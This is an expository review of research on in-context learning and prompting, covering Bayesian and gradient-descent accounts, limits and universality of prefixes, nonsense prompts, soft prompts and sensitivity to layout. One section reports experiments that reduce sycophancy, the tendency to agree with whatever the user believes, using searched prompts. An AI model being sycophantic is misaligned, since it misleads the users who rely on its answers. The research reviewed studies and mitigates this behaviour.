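Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the training data. A short biography often goes from a name to a nationality to an occupation, and other kinds of document have other habits. A model that predicts the next word well has to work out which kind of document it is reading. The theory assumes that every training document follows a hidden concept $\theta$, that the model has learned the distribution of documents perfectly, and that all the demonstrations in a prompt follow one of the concepts from training. The model's prediction is then an average over concepts:

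$$p(y \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_\theta p(y \mid \text{prompt}, \theta)\,p(\theta \mid \text{prompt}), \qquad p(\theta \mid \text{prompt}) \propto p(\text{prompt} \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)$$

The right-hand formula is Bayes' rule. A concept gains weight if it was common in training (a high prior $p(\theta)$) and if it makes the prompt probable.

One of the paper's prompts is "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". Suppose, with invented numbers, that only two concepts are possible: names are followed by nationalities in 10% of training documents and by occupations in the other 90%. Suppose also that each finished example is ten times as probable under the nationality concept. The odds for nationality start at 1 to 9 (10%), rise to 10 to 9 (53%) after Einstein, and reach 100 to 9 (92%) after Gandhi. If "Polish" has a probability of 60% under the nationality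 concept and 4% under the other, the model's probability for "Polish" rises from 10% with no examples to 33% after one and 55% after two, with no change to the weights.

Prompts contain transitions that are rare in training documents. Few biographies, for example, jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that the model still settles on the right concept as demonstrations accumulate, provided that the evidence each one gives for that concept over the alternatives outweighs the misleading effect of the unusual transitions. Longer demonstrations meet this condition more easily because their inputs also provide evidence. This fits Min and colleagues' finding that unrelated input sentences hurt performance.

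To test the theory, Xie and colleagues trained small transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network, on artificial text with five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the demonstrations. In-context learning failed when the training text had only one concept or had random transitions, so the mixture of concepts seems to matter. Other results don't follow from the theory. On one version of the data, a 12-layer transformer and an LSTM predicted held-out text about equally well, but with demonstrations the transformer reached 81% accuracy and the LSTM reached 96%. Reordering the same four demonstrations also changed a transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40%.

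The most serious objection concerns new tasks. In-context learning failed in these experiments when the prompt followed a concept absent from training, yet large language models can follow flipped or arbitrary labels. A defender can reply that a large model's training data contains something as general as "apply whatever labelling the examples use". That may be true, but then the theory predicts very little unless someone specifies the concepts and their priors in advance.

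Where the concepts are known, the Bayesian view can identify limits on prompting. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) derives conditions under which no prompt can produce a target behaviour and the weights must be changed. For example, suppose a model has learned to predict tosses of coins with every possible bias, all equally common. After a long run with 70% heads, it will estimate the bias at about 0.7. But no run of tosses will make it treat 0.2 and 0.8 as the only two likely biases, because mixed results point to a bias in between.

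### Adding up evidence and steering

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication of odds into addition. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, use this to bring steering vectors into the same theory. For a concept $c$, such as a persona, and its opposite $c'$, they write

$$\log\frac{p(c \mid \text{prompt})}{p(c' \mid \text{prompt})} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha} + a\,m$$

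where $b$ is the prior, $N$ the number of demonstrations and $m$ the strength of the steering vector. Demonstrations add evidence, while the vector adds the same amount whatever the input, as a change in prior belief would. With $b=-6$, $\gamma=2$ and $\alpha=0.5$, the model needs nine demonstrations to reach even odds, since $2\sqrt{9}=6$. A vector that adds 2 reduces the number to four.

The main test used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Bigelow and colleagues asked the model whether it would make a given statement, after showing it up to 128 demonstrations that answered such questions as a particular persona, such as a narcissist. They fitted the four constants to the model's average answers and predicted its behaviour at steering strengths they had left out of the fit. Across five personas, the predicted and actual probabilities had a correlation of 0.98. The formula also predicted how many demonstrations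 the model needed before the persona's answers became the more likely ones, with a correlation of 0.97.

These fits are impressive, but they are better evidence that the effects of demonstrations and steering add together than that the model performs Bayesian inference. When a model chooses between "Yes" and "No", the last step of the transformer makes its probability an S-shaped function of the difference between two logits, so any two influences that add up in that difference would produce the same curves. The exponent also departs from ideal Bayesian inference. An ideal observer who treats the demonstrations as independent evidence counts each one in full, which means $\alpha=0$, but Bigelow and colleagues introduced the discount to match earlier observations that evidence accumulates more slowly. The formula failed at high steering strengths, and in one model, phi-4-mini-instruct, steering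 had no clear effect.

### Same answer, different belief

A Bayesian belief has a strength as well as a content. After $k$ heads in $n$ tosses of an unknown coin, an observer who began with no preference should predict heads with probability

$$p = \frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

One head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both give a predicted probability of heads of 0.5. One more head raises the prediction to 0.60 in the first case but only to 0.51 in the second. A test that measures only the current prediction would miss this difference.

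Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, therefore followed what happened next, in nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. They gave a model 64 tosses either as a full list or as a summary of the counts, then added sixteen new tosses and measured how far its estimate moved. From this they calculated how many new tosses the old belief was worth:

$$w = m\,\frac{a}{S}$$

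Here $m$ is the number of new tosses, $a$ is how strongly the final estimate still depends on the old evidence, and $S$ is how strongly it depends on the new evidence. For an ideal observer, $w$ is 64 in both formats. Across the nine models, $w$ ranged from 20 to 53 for the list and from 9 to 151 for the summary, and the largest model came no closer to 64 than the smallest.

The question mattered as well as the format. When the prompt told a model the coin's rate, no new evidence changed its answer to one question, but on another question with the same correct answer, the model gave the stated rate as much weight as 54 tosses. The weights were nearly right, at 58 to 67, when a reasoning step first wrote the counts into the context. Li, Wu and colleagues conclude that these models hold an answer without the evidence behind it, and recover the strength of the belief by rereading the text. This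 counts against the idea that a model carries a proper posterior, though the models still respond to evidence in the right direction most of the time.

The steering results are also hard to reconcile with Bigelow and colleagues' formula, in which the vector's contribution stays in the sum no matter how much evidence follows. In the two 8-billion-parameter models, a vector could produce the same prediction as a list of tosses, but sixteen new tosses erased its effect, while a neutral passage of the same length did not. The effect did persist in a model that replaces most of its attention with a recurrent state, so whether it lasts depends on the architecture.

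An experiment with differently ordered prompts suggests how such deviations could arise. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, gave Pythia-410M prompts with 200 letters, each B or C, and measured its preference between two answer words. Raising the number of Bs from 50 to 150 changed the preference. Ablating one to twelve attention heads, depending on how the letters were arranged, removed 65.5 to 91.6% of this change. In a task written in ordinary English, the model had to say which state more reports supported. Ablating eight heads chosen with artificial prompts lowered its accuracy on this task by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads.

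But rearranging the letters without changing the counts moved the preference by 0.3 to 1.8 logits, more than some changes in the counts did. An observer who treats every letter as independent evidence would ignore their order. This shows that the heads respond to something other than a count, though it isn't exactly an error, because the prompts had no correct answer.

### A training step inside the forward pass

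In ordinary training, gradient descent measures a network's error on some examples and shifts the weights slightly to reduce that error. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a transformer can produce the result of such a step from the demonstrations in its prompt, without changing its weights. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) gives a compact version of the construction.

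Let every demonstration be a pair $(x_i, y_i)$, and let the task be to predict $y$ as $\omega \cdot x$ for some unknown $\omega$. Starting from $\omega_0$, one gradient step on the squared error gives this prediction for a new input $x$:

$$\hat y = \omega_0 \cdot x + \eta\sum_i (y_i - \omega_0 \cdot x_i)\,(x_i \cdot x)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Every demonstration contributes its error, multiplied by how well its input matches the new one. An attention head likewise adds up values according to how well keys match a query, so with suitable weights a head and the layer after it can compute the whole sum.

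With $\omega_0=0$, $\eta=0.1$ and the demonstrations $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$, one step of gradient descent moves $\omega$ to $0.1\,(1\cdot 2+2\cdot 4)=1$, which gives a prediction of 3 for the input 3. The head computes the same prediction as $0.1\,(2\cdot 3+4\cdot 6)=3$, without computing $\omega$.

The construction relies on four conditions: each demonstration fits into a single token, attention has no softmax, the weights have particular values, and the task is linear regression. Training can produce such weights. According to Dherin and colleagues, von Oswald's group showed that transformers with linear attention, trained on tasks of this kind, learn updates analogous to gradient descent. Dherin and colleagues also trained a transformer on linear regression, but with ordinary softmax attention. They compared the effect of putting demonstrations in the prompt with the effect of training the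 feed-forward weights on the same demonstrations. The error fell in similar ways, and the weight change equivalent to the prompt pointed in much the same direction as the change from training.

The case is much weaker for large language models. A demonstration in text covers many tokens, so earlier heads would first have to bring its input and label together. The key-value circuit for arbitrary labels shows that heads can do this, but Gao and Gao found no step in that circuit that resembled fitting a rule. Real models are also sensitive to the order of the demonstrations, whereas a single gradient step gives the same result for any order.

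Gradient descent is also hard to tell apart from lookup. When $\omega_0=0$, the formula reduces to $\eta\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\cdot x)$, a vote in which demonstrations similar to the query count for more. A model that copies labels from similar examples does roughly the same thing. The theories differ when the model can already partly predict the answer without the demonstrations. Under gradient descent, a demonstration that the model would have got right has an error of zero and should contribute nothing, whereas in a lookup it contributes as much as any other equally similar demonstration. Testing this difference on language models would be more useful than showing again that their heads attend to similar examples.

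### Context as a temporary change to the weights

Dherin and colleagues also have a more general result that needs no regression task and no special attention. Consider the last token of a prompt. Let attention produce the vector $a$ there without the context and $a'$ with it, and let $W$ be the first weight matrix of the feed-forward network that follows. The question is whether some change $\Delta$ to the weights could replace the context, so that

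$$(W+\Delta)\,a = W a'$$

This requires $\Delta a = W(a'-a)$. One solution is

$$\Delta = \frac{W(a'-a)\,a^\top}{\lVert a\rVert^2}$$

because multiplying it by $a$ produces $a^\top a=\lVert a\rVert^2$, which cancels the denominator. $\Delta$ is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one, the simplest kind of matrix other than zero. It is also the smallest change that works, measured by the sum of its squared entries.

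For example, let

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad a=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad a'=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

The context adds $(0,1)$ to the attention output, and $W$ turns this into $(0,2)$. Hence

$$\Delta=\begin{pmatrix}0\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad (W+\Delta)\,a=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}=Wa'$$

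The changed weights without the context give exactly what the original weights give with it.

A real transformer also adds the attention output directly to the residual stream, so the exact replacement has a second part, a vector $a'-a$ added to the block's output, which has the same form as a steering vector. In a 10-layer transformer trained on linear regression, the patched network run without the context matched the original run with it to within about one part in a million. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended the identity to every token position and to later blocks, and checked it on similar regression tasks.

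The trouble is that $\Delta$ depends on $a$, and $a$ depends on the query. Suppose that a different query gives $a=(0,1)$ without the context and $(1,1)$ with it. The correct output is again $(1,2)$. With the $\Delta$ from the earlier query, the network returns $(0,2)$, the same as if there had been no context at all. The new query needs a different update:

$$\Delta=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

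The identity does not show that a model can learn a rule from its context and apply it to the next query, since it would also hold for random text and an untrained network. Dherin and colleagues say that the equivalence is mathematical and that the model never computes this update. They can rewrite the token-by-token updates as gradient descent, but they point out that this is partly a matter of algebra. Any series of changes $W_{i+1}=W_i+G_i$ counts as gradient descent on the loss $-\mathrm{tr}(G_i^\top W)/h$ with step size $h$, if we can choose a new loss for every step.

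Dherin and colleagues tested how well one fixed update could serve many queries, using a single-layer transformer on linear regression. They fitted one update to between 1 and 100 queries and tested it on 100 others. With few queries, the update worked only for the ones it was fitted to. As the number grew, its outputs on new queries approached those of the model with the full context. This is evidence that one update can be reused across queries, though only in a toy model. Xiong and colleagues ran a similar test in language models with their task operators and had partial success.

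### Do the accounts compete?

The regression example shows how one model could satisfy all of them. A Bayesian who expects $\omega$ to be near zero estimates it as

$$\omega=\frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2+\lambda}$$

where a larger $\lambda$ means a firmer expectation. With the demonstrations $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$ and $\lambda=5$, the estimate is $10/10=1$, exactly what the gradient step gave. A third demonstration, $(3,6)$, separates them. The Bayesian estimate rises to $28/19$, or about 1.5, while one gradient step with the same step size overshoots the true value of 2 and lands on 2.8. The rank-one identity holds either way and so predicts neither number.

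In terms of Marr's levels, the Bayesian account describes what a model computes, and the gradient account describes a procedure for computing it. They conflict only once someone specifies the prior, the step size and the number of steps. The weight-change account is compatible with both because it redescribes whatever attention did as a change in weights.

For language models, a lookup over stored examples probably explains more than either of the first two theories taken strictly. Such a lookup could also produce approximately Bayesian behavior. In Gao and Gao's formula, the share of attention on matching labels grows more slowly with each added demonstration. This slowing might explain Bigelow and colleagues' discount, but nobody has tested the link.

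### What a prefix cannot change

A theory of prompting should also cover what prompts can't do. The clearest limit follows from the softmax in attention. In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) analyse *prefixes*, which are vectors that researchers can set freely and place before the content in every layer. A text prompt also leaves a vector at each of its positions in each layer, so every text prompt corresponds to some prefix, and any limit on what prefixes can do also applies to text prompts.

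Let $z_{ts}$ be the score between the query at position $t$ and the key at content position $s$. A prefix adds terms to the denominator of the softmax and nothing else:

$$A'_{t,s}=\frac{e^{z_{ts}}}{\sum_{r\,\in\,\text{content}}e^{z_{tr}}+\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{prefix}}e^{z_{tp}}}=(1-\lambda_t)\,A_{t,s}$$

Here $A_{t,s}$ is the attention weight without the prefix and $\lambda_t$ is the share of attention that the prefix takes, so $1-\lambda_t$ is the $w$ in Xiong and colleagues' equation for demonstrations. If a head divides its attention among three content tokens as 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a prefix takes half of that attention, the weights become 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and the first token still gets twice as much as the second. If a task needs this head to concentrate on the third token, no prefix can make it do so within that layer.

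Petrov and colleagues conclude that prompts and prefixes can bring out or combine skills that a model acquired in training, but cannot teach it a task that needs new attention patterns. Changing the weights can teach it such a task, even with no more adjustable numbers than the prefix has. This agrees fairly well with the experiments on arbitrary labels, where the demonstrations supplied a new mapping but the model already had the heads that matched sentences by class.

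This limit applies only within one layer and for given content vectors. A prefix changes the layer's output, which changes the queries and keys in the next layer, so later heads may well rank the content tokens differently. The effect on a layer's output is strictly a bias in a fixed direction, as Petrov and colleagues describe it, only when the prefix has one vector. With several vectors, their mixture can vary from query to query.

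*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes changed attention patterns considerably in its experiments, and that longer prefixes changed them more. This is compatible with the derivation, because moving attention from the content to the prefix also changes the pattern. But the prefixes still performed badly, so the paper suggests that the cause is something other than an inability to change attention patterns.

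Text prompts are also limited by their number. Suppose a prompt, a query and a reply each consist of one token from a vocabulary of three. There are 27 ways to assign replies to the three queries but only three prompts, so a given model can produce at most three of these assignments. A learned vector avoids this limit because it can take infinitely many values, and Petrov and colleagues built a transformer in which a single vector can select any assignment. Vectors can also produce more outputs than tokens do in a trained model. LLaMA-7B gave 24,426 different completions when prompted with each of its 32,000 tokens in turn, while varying one input vector produced at least 46,812 different ten-token sequences.

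### Proofs that a suitable prompt exists

Petrov, Torr and Bibi's *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024) seems to contradict their result from a year earlier. It proves that, with the right prefix, a single attention head can approximate any continuous function, and it bounds the prefix length needed for a desired precision. Functions that turn one sequence into another need more layers, and *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (2025) notes that the required depth grows in proportion to sequence length.

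Both results can be true, because a prefix that takes nearly all the attention makes the relative weights on the content irrelevant. The prefix can then hold the function itself. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, build prefixes that make attention imitate a classical method for estimating a function from samples, the Nadaraya–Watson estimator:

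$$\hat f(x)=\frac{\sum_i K(x,x_i)\,y_i}{\sum_i K(x,x_i)}$$

The $x_i$ are sample points, the $y_i$ are the function's values there, and $K$ is large when $x$ is close to $x_i$. To approximate squaring, for example, the prefix could store 8.41 for the input 2.9 and 9.61 for 3.1. The input 3 is halfway between 2.9 and 3.1, so averaging the two stored values gives 9.01, close to the true value of 9. More sample points improve the approximation but lengthen the prefix. In this construction, the prefix supplies the function's values and the network only interpolates between them.

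Other proofs replace the table of values with a program. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that there is a single transformer of finite size that can compute any computable function, given the right prompt. In 2026, *In-Context Universal Approximation, Compositional Generalization, and Algorithm Emulation* showed that a transformer with fixed weights can carry out computations that the prompt specifies, and that it can combine prompts for simple subprograms and execute their composition in one pass or several.

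These theorems prove that there is at least one transformer for which every function has a prompt, but not that every transformer, or any particular trained one, has this property. Similarly, someone can prove that an interpreter for a programming language can run any program, but that proof doesn't show that a given spreadsheet or game will run whatever code one types into it. To show that a trained language model interprets prompts as programs, researchers would have to find the interpreter in its weights.

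### Why existence is not enough

Even when a suitable prompt exists, finding it may be hard. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that deciding whether any prompt of ordinary tokens can bring a given transformer's error below a given level is NP-complete. The prompts they consider are no longer than some polynomial in the length of the answers. Checking a proposed prompt is quick, but a fast method that always found one would also solve a huge family of hard problems for which no fast method is known. The result holds even for a task with a single question and answer.

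The theorem describes the worst case. Its proof turns a logic puzzle into a specially built transformer, and the models people use probably don't contain such puzzles. People often find useful prompts, but the theorem implies that no fast procedure is guaranteed to find the best prompt for every model and task, unless those puzzles turn out to be solvable quickly.

Yu and colleagues also prove that text prompts are incomplete, meaning that for certain sets of questions, no transformer with fixed weights can produce every possible set of answers through prompts of polynomial length. This is compatible with the universality results, which rely on vectors with arbitrary values, prompts that may grow very long, or a narrower range of targets.

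Their advice to keep the prompt's length in proportion to the answer's is less convincing. They base it on a proof that, with high probability, a prompt much shorter than the task helps little, and one much longer makes the transformer give the same answer to all queries of the same length that end in the same token. But in Bigelow and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B gave one-word answers after as many as 128 demonstrations, and it matched the persona more reliably as demonstrations were added, even though "Yes" was right for half the statements and "No" for the other half. A trained model can evidently still base its answers on the question after a very long prompt.

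Yu and colleagues show that when a prompt is tuned on a set of examples, its good performance carries over to new cases only if there are at least roughly as many examples as tokens in the prompt. A 200-token prompt tuned on 20 examples may work well only on those 20.

Hsu and Lai's theorem is the best reason not to infer too much from universality. It applies to a single attention layer with random, untrained weights, steered by vectors whose size and number depend on the precision required. That network would not follow the instruction "translate this into French", so universality, which it shares with trained language models, cannot explain why those models respond to it.

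## Prompts that are not ordinary sentences: nonsense strings, learned vectors and structured text

A trained model usually translates when a prompt asks for a translation. Researchers can test whether the instruction means much the same to the model as to the person who wrote it by replacing it with a wrong or meaningless one and keeping the rest of the prompt the same. If the model relies on the meaning of the words, it should fail or do whatever task the new words describe.

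### Instructions for the wrong task

In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) tested whether models could tell if the first sentence in a pair implied the second. They joined the sentences with more than 30 templates. Some templates contained the right question, such as "Are we justified in saying that". Others contained a question about whether the text was grammatical or was sports news, or an irrelevant remark about soup stock. A few had no linking text.

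T0++, an 11-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions on many other tasks, gave the most striking result. Without any examples, it scored 78% with a proper question and also 78% with "Is that grammatically correct?" All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that took the question literally would have answered "yes" every time and scored 52.7%. T0++ still scored 72% when the prompt was a remark that inflections are annoying and that Middle English had thankfully dropped most of them. It was evidently not following the literal meaning of these prompts.

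Averaged across templates, though, T0++ did better with proper instructions than with any other kind, while a related 3-billion-parameter model did no better with proper instructions than with misleading ones. Models without instruction training scored barely above chance when given no examples, so Webson and Pavlick adjusted the weights of most of them on up to 256 examples. Irrelevant templates then worked as well as proper ones, but that result mainly reflects how fast a model learns, because it can learn the task from the examples. GPT-3 is a better test, since it was given 16 examples in the prompt and its weights stayed fixed. It did worse only with the templates that had no linking text.

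The layout probably supplied much of the information about the task that the wording didn't. Two sentences with a yes-or-no question between them look like an inference problem, whatever the question is. ALBERT, a small model, learned nearly as fast as it did with the average proper instruction when one layout had only an answer slot between the sentences and no linking text. This resembles the task recognition that Pan and colleagues described for demonstrations.

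The models were more sensitive to the meaning of the answer words. After training on 32 examples, ALBERT's median accuracy was 22.2 percentage points lower when "yes" meant "not implied" and "no" meant "implied" than when the two words had their usual meanings. An irrelevant question with "yes" and "no" as answers often worked much better than a proper question with "cat" and "dog" as answers. So the models used the meaning of some words, but often not the ones that a person would take as the instruction.

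### Searching for unrelated prompts that work

Webson and Pavlick wrote their templates by hand. Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, instead searched for prompts that perform well despite being unrelated to the task. A language model wrote candidates that avoided the task's vocabulary, the researchers scored them on practice questions, and the model then wrote variations on the best ones. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, over seven benchmarks, from school arithmetic to medicine. The general prompts are standard ones such as "think step by step", and the program PromptWizard optimises a relevant prompt for each benchmark.

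| Model | Best general prompt | PromptWizard | Unrelated prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 43.8 | 39.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 37.9 | 34.1 | 37.7 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 49.4 | 58.1 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 60.1 | 68.0 | 73.2 |

The best prompt for OLMo-3-7B on school arithmetic was the "Directive of the Dim Lantern", in which a flame "burns away all fog to show the single clear step forward". The model reached 89.7% accuracy with this prompt, compared with 77.0% when told to think step by step.

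This prompt is more relevant than it looks, because it asks for one result, without detours, on a final line, even though it never mentions arithmetic. Many of the other prompts describe the form of the answer through a metaphor. One tells the model to file one of four catalogue cards, which Batorski and colleagues explain stand for the four answer options. They also looked for one prompt per model that would work on all seven benchmarks. The best one for Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.3% and is an ordinary instruction about format, with no story. It tells the model to give only the result and leave out conversation, context and justification.

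Such an instruction could have helped because the researchers limited replies to 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words. A model that reasons at length may run out of space before it reaches an answer, so a prompt that makes it brief would raise its score. The limit might explain why Qwen3.5-27B solved only 33% of the competition problems in the MATH500 benchmark when prompted to think step by step, a very low score for a model of its kind. But brevity doesn't obviously explain why the model's best prompt on MATH500, which asks it to describe a scribe copying a forbidden text by candlelight, raised accuracy to 46%. Comparing the lengths of the replies would help show whether brevity caused that gain too.

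Batorski and colleagues also replaced most of the words with meaningless strings of letters, digits and punctuation. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Qwen3.5-27B scored 55.2% with gibberish, 54.4% with a readable unrelated prompt and 41.1% with the best general prompt. They conclude that structural constraints alone can change behaviour, but the gibberish prompt they print also includes the plain English phrases "Pick the mark", "No extra text" and "Do not write more", which may account for most of the effect.

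Results for more specific behaviour support this reading. The researchers searched for prompts that would make a model always choose option A. In Qwen3.5-27B, a readable prompt did this on 99.7% of the GPQA questions, compared with 92.2% for the direct order "Always pick the first answer" and 56.7% for gibberish. The readable example they print describes a cave where only the first breath leaves a visible cloud, and it presents the first option as the only one that counts, so a person could work out its purpose. When the model had to do something specific, it seems to have needed a prompt with the relevant meaning, even if a metaphor conveyed it.

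Metaphor worked less well for properties of numbers. Qwen3.5-27B gave a prime number 65.7% of the time when told to always do so, but only 15.4% of the time when the prompt was about a single object that "cannot be arranged in rows". For even numbers, the rates were 89.5% with the direct instruction and 68.9% with the metaphor. The 68.9% may not be an effect of the prompt at all, because there is no figure for how often the answers would have been even under a neutral prompt.

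The prompts transferred poorly. A prompt found on medical questions reduced OLMo-3-7B's accuracy on school arithmetic to 14.2%. Batorski and colleagues take this as a sign of idiosyncratic interactions between model, benchmark and prompt. Answer format may also have contributed, because the prompts they print for individual multiple-choice benchmarks request a letter, while arithmetic problems need a number. Poor transfer to a different model is better evidence of idiosyncrasy. The arithmetic prompt found for OLMo-3-7B gave Qwen3.5-0.8B an accuracy of 37.8%, compared with 53.2% for that model's own best unrelated prompt.

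### Searching by the effect on activations

All of these searches judged prompts by the answers they produced. Saini, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, judged them by the activations they produced. To reduce sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user believes, they first computed an average-difference steering vector $v$ from sycophantic and other examples. They then looked for eight-token prompts $t$ with a high value of

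$$f(t) = -\frac{e(t)\cdot v}{\lVert e(t)\rVert}$$

where $e(t)$ is the activation at the prompt's last token in a fairly late layer. A high value means that the activation points away from sycophancy. A second term penalised prompts that the model itself found improbable. The search repeatedly replaced single tokens, using gradients to choose promising replacements, and placed the candidates alongside practice questions so that they would work in varied contexts.

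In another version of the method, $v$ came from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents an activation as a small number of active features, many of which people can interpret. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model preferred the sycophantic answer. At 50%, the model has no overall tendency to agree or disagree.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-4B |
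|---|---|---|---|
| No added prompt | 72.5 | 86.0 | 82.0 |
| Handwritten prompt | 70.5 | 72.0 | 80.0 |
| Steering vector added directly | 54.5 | 79.0 | 80.0 |
| Prompt found with a random direction | 74.1 | 84.6 | 81.5 |
| Prompt found with average activations | 49.9 | 50.6 | 62.7 |
| Prompt found with sparse features | 49.8 | 50.0 | 70.7 |

The paper's main comparison, 49.9% against 79.2%, averages the results for Llama and Qwen and leaves out Gemma, where the method worked less well. In a control test, prompts chosen to move activations along a random direction had almost no effect on sycophancy, so the choice of direction mattered.

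Many of the prompts are nonsense to a reader. One that steered Llama away from sycophancy was "Confederate Telegraph, its editor and publisher,". Others stayed close to English when the search started from an English sentence. "It is important to correct misconceptions respectfully" left the error rate at 71.2%, while the fragment "question. It is essential to correct misconceptions", which a reader would hardly distinguish from it, reduced the rate to 51.7%.

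It is less clear that these prompts make a model more honest. A model that chose its answers at random would also score 50%, and Saini and colleagues describe behaviour under the sparse-feature prompts as statistically indistinguishable from random choice. They also found that some prompts contained the letter "b", which makes the answer "B" more likely, perhaps through the induction heads that copy earlier tokens. In questions where the sycophantic answer is usually "A", this lowers the score without making the model less inclined to agree with the user. The prompts had little effect on how well Llama and Gemma predicted Wikipedia text and made Qwen somewhat worse at it. This suggests they did little general damage, but the test can't show whether the models still took the user's claim into account.

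A competing method, which had GPT-4o criticise and rewrite prompts in ordinary language, got similar results without using nonsense. Its average error rate over three behaviours and three models was 47.4%, compared with 45.8% and 46.4% for the two methods that used activations.

### Prompts made of vectors

A search over words can only choose from a fixed vocabulary. Researchers can instead skip the words and learn the input vectors directly. Brian Lester, Rami Al-Rfou and Noah Constant of Google introduced a simple version of such soft prompts in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021). Training goes as follows:

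1. Choose a number of vectors, say 20, and give them starting values, either at random or copied from words.
2. Put them in front of the vectors for an input $x$, run the model and measure how improbable it makes the correct output $y$.
3. Calculate how a small change in each number of the soft prompt would alter this error.
4. Change the soft prompt slightly in the direction that reduces the error, leave the model's weights alone, and repeat with more examples.

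If $P$ is the soft prompt, $E(x)$ the vectors of the input and $\theta$ the fixed weights, the training looks for

$$P^* = \arg\min_P\; -\sum_{(x,y)} \log p_\theta\big(y \mid [P;\,E(x)]\big)$$

A soft prompt is tiny compared with the model. Five vectors of 4,096 numbers each come to 20,480 numbers. On a set of language tasks, soft prompts did worse than retraining all the weights in small T5 models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew and had roughly closed at 11 billion parameters. These soft prompts enter only at the bottom of the network, whereas the prefixes that Petrov and colleagues analysed supply vectors in every layer.

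As Webson and Pavlick point out, the trained vectors often don't correspond to any real word. One way to interpret them is to find the words whose vectors lie nearest to each one. Lester and colleagues tried this and found that the words nearest to a given vector tended to have similar meanings, and that the names of the answer categories sometimes appeared among them.

Daniel Khashabi and colleagues showed in *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) that such readings can be completely wrong. They trained soft prompts for one task while pulling them towards a text of their choice:

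$$\min_P\; L(P) + \gamma\, d\big(P,\,E(\text{text})\big)$$

Here $L$ is the error on the task, $d$ is a distance, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly training pulls the soft prompt toward the chosen text. That text could describe a different task, or even one that contradicted the task being trained. Training still produced soft prompts whose nearest words were exactly the chosen text and whose accuracy was within about 2% of the best soft prompt of the same length. These experiments used GPT-2 models, which are very small by current standards.

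A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose the vector for "cat" is (0, 0) and the nearest other word is at (4, 0). The soft prompts (1, 1) and (1, −1) both have "cat" as their nearest word. If an attention head in the first layer uses only the second coordinate, the two prompts have opposite effects on it, and later layers can amplify the difference. In a real model, a vector can move away from a word in thousands of dimensions without coming closer to another word.

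Khashabi and colleagues' result shows that the words nearest to a soft prompt can't establish what it does, since a prompt for sorting news and a prompt for the opposite of some other task could have the same nearest words. They deliberately trained their prompts to be misleading, so the result doesn't show that ordinary soft prompts usually do something very different from what their nearest words suggest. A better check is to give the model the decoded words as a text prompt and see whether it behaves the same way as it does with the soft prompt. Researchers could also use patching to test whether the soft prompt produces the same task vector as a written instruction. The same caution applies to the vectors that an image encoder feeds into a language model.

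### Layout and code

Details of ordinary text that a reader barely notices can also affect a model. Webson and Pavlick found that punctuation had a large effect when the template was irrelevant, but a much smaller one when the template contained a proper instruction. Melanie Sclar and colleagues studied layout more systematically in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2024). They kept a prompt's words and examples the same and changed only formatting, such as capital letters, spaces and the separator between a field's name and its content. In the most extreme case, LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy differed by 76 percentage points between layouts. Larger models, more demonstrations and instruction tuning did not remove this sensitivity.

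Li and colleagues found that formatting tokens carry information about the task, so some sensitivity to layout is unsurprising. But a changed layout can also lower a score without making the model worse at the task. For example, if the scoring program accepts only "B", a layout that leads the model to write "The answer is B" results in a score of zero.

Andong Hua and colleagues tested this second possibility in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), using six benchmarks and twelve prompt templates on seven models, including members of the GPT and Gemini families. Much of the variation came from scoring methods that matched answers rigidly or relied on the probabilities of fixed answer strings. When another language model judged whether each answer was correct, the differences between templates shrank substantially. Sclar and colleagues' largest figures are therefore a poor guide to how much a recent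 model's ability depends on layout, though they still matter to anyone whose software expects answers in a fixed form.

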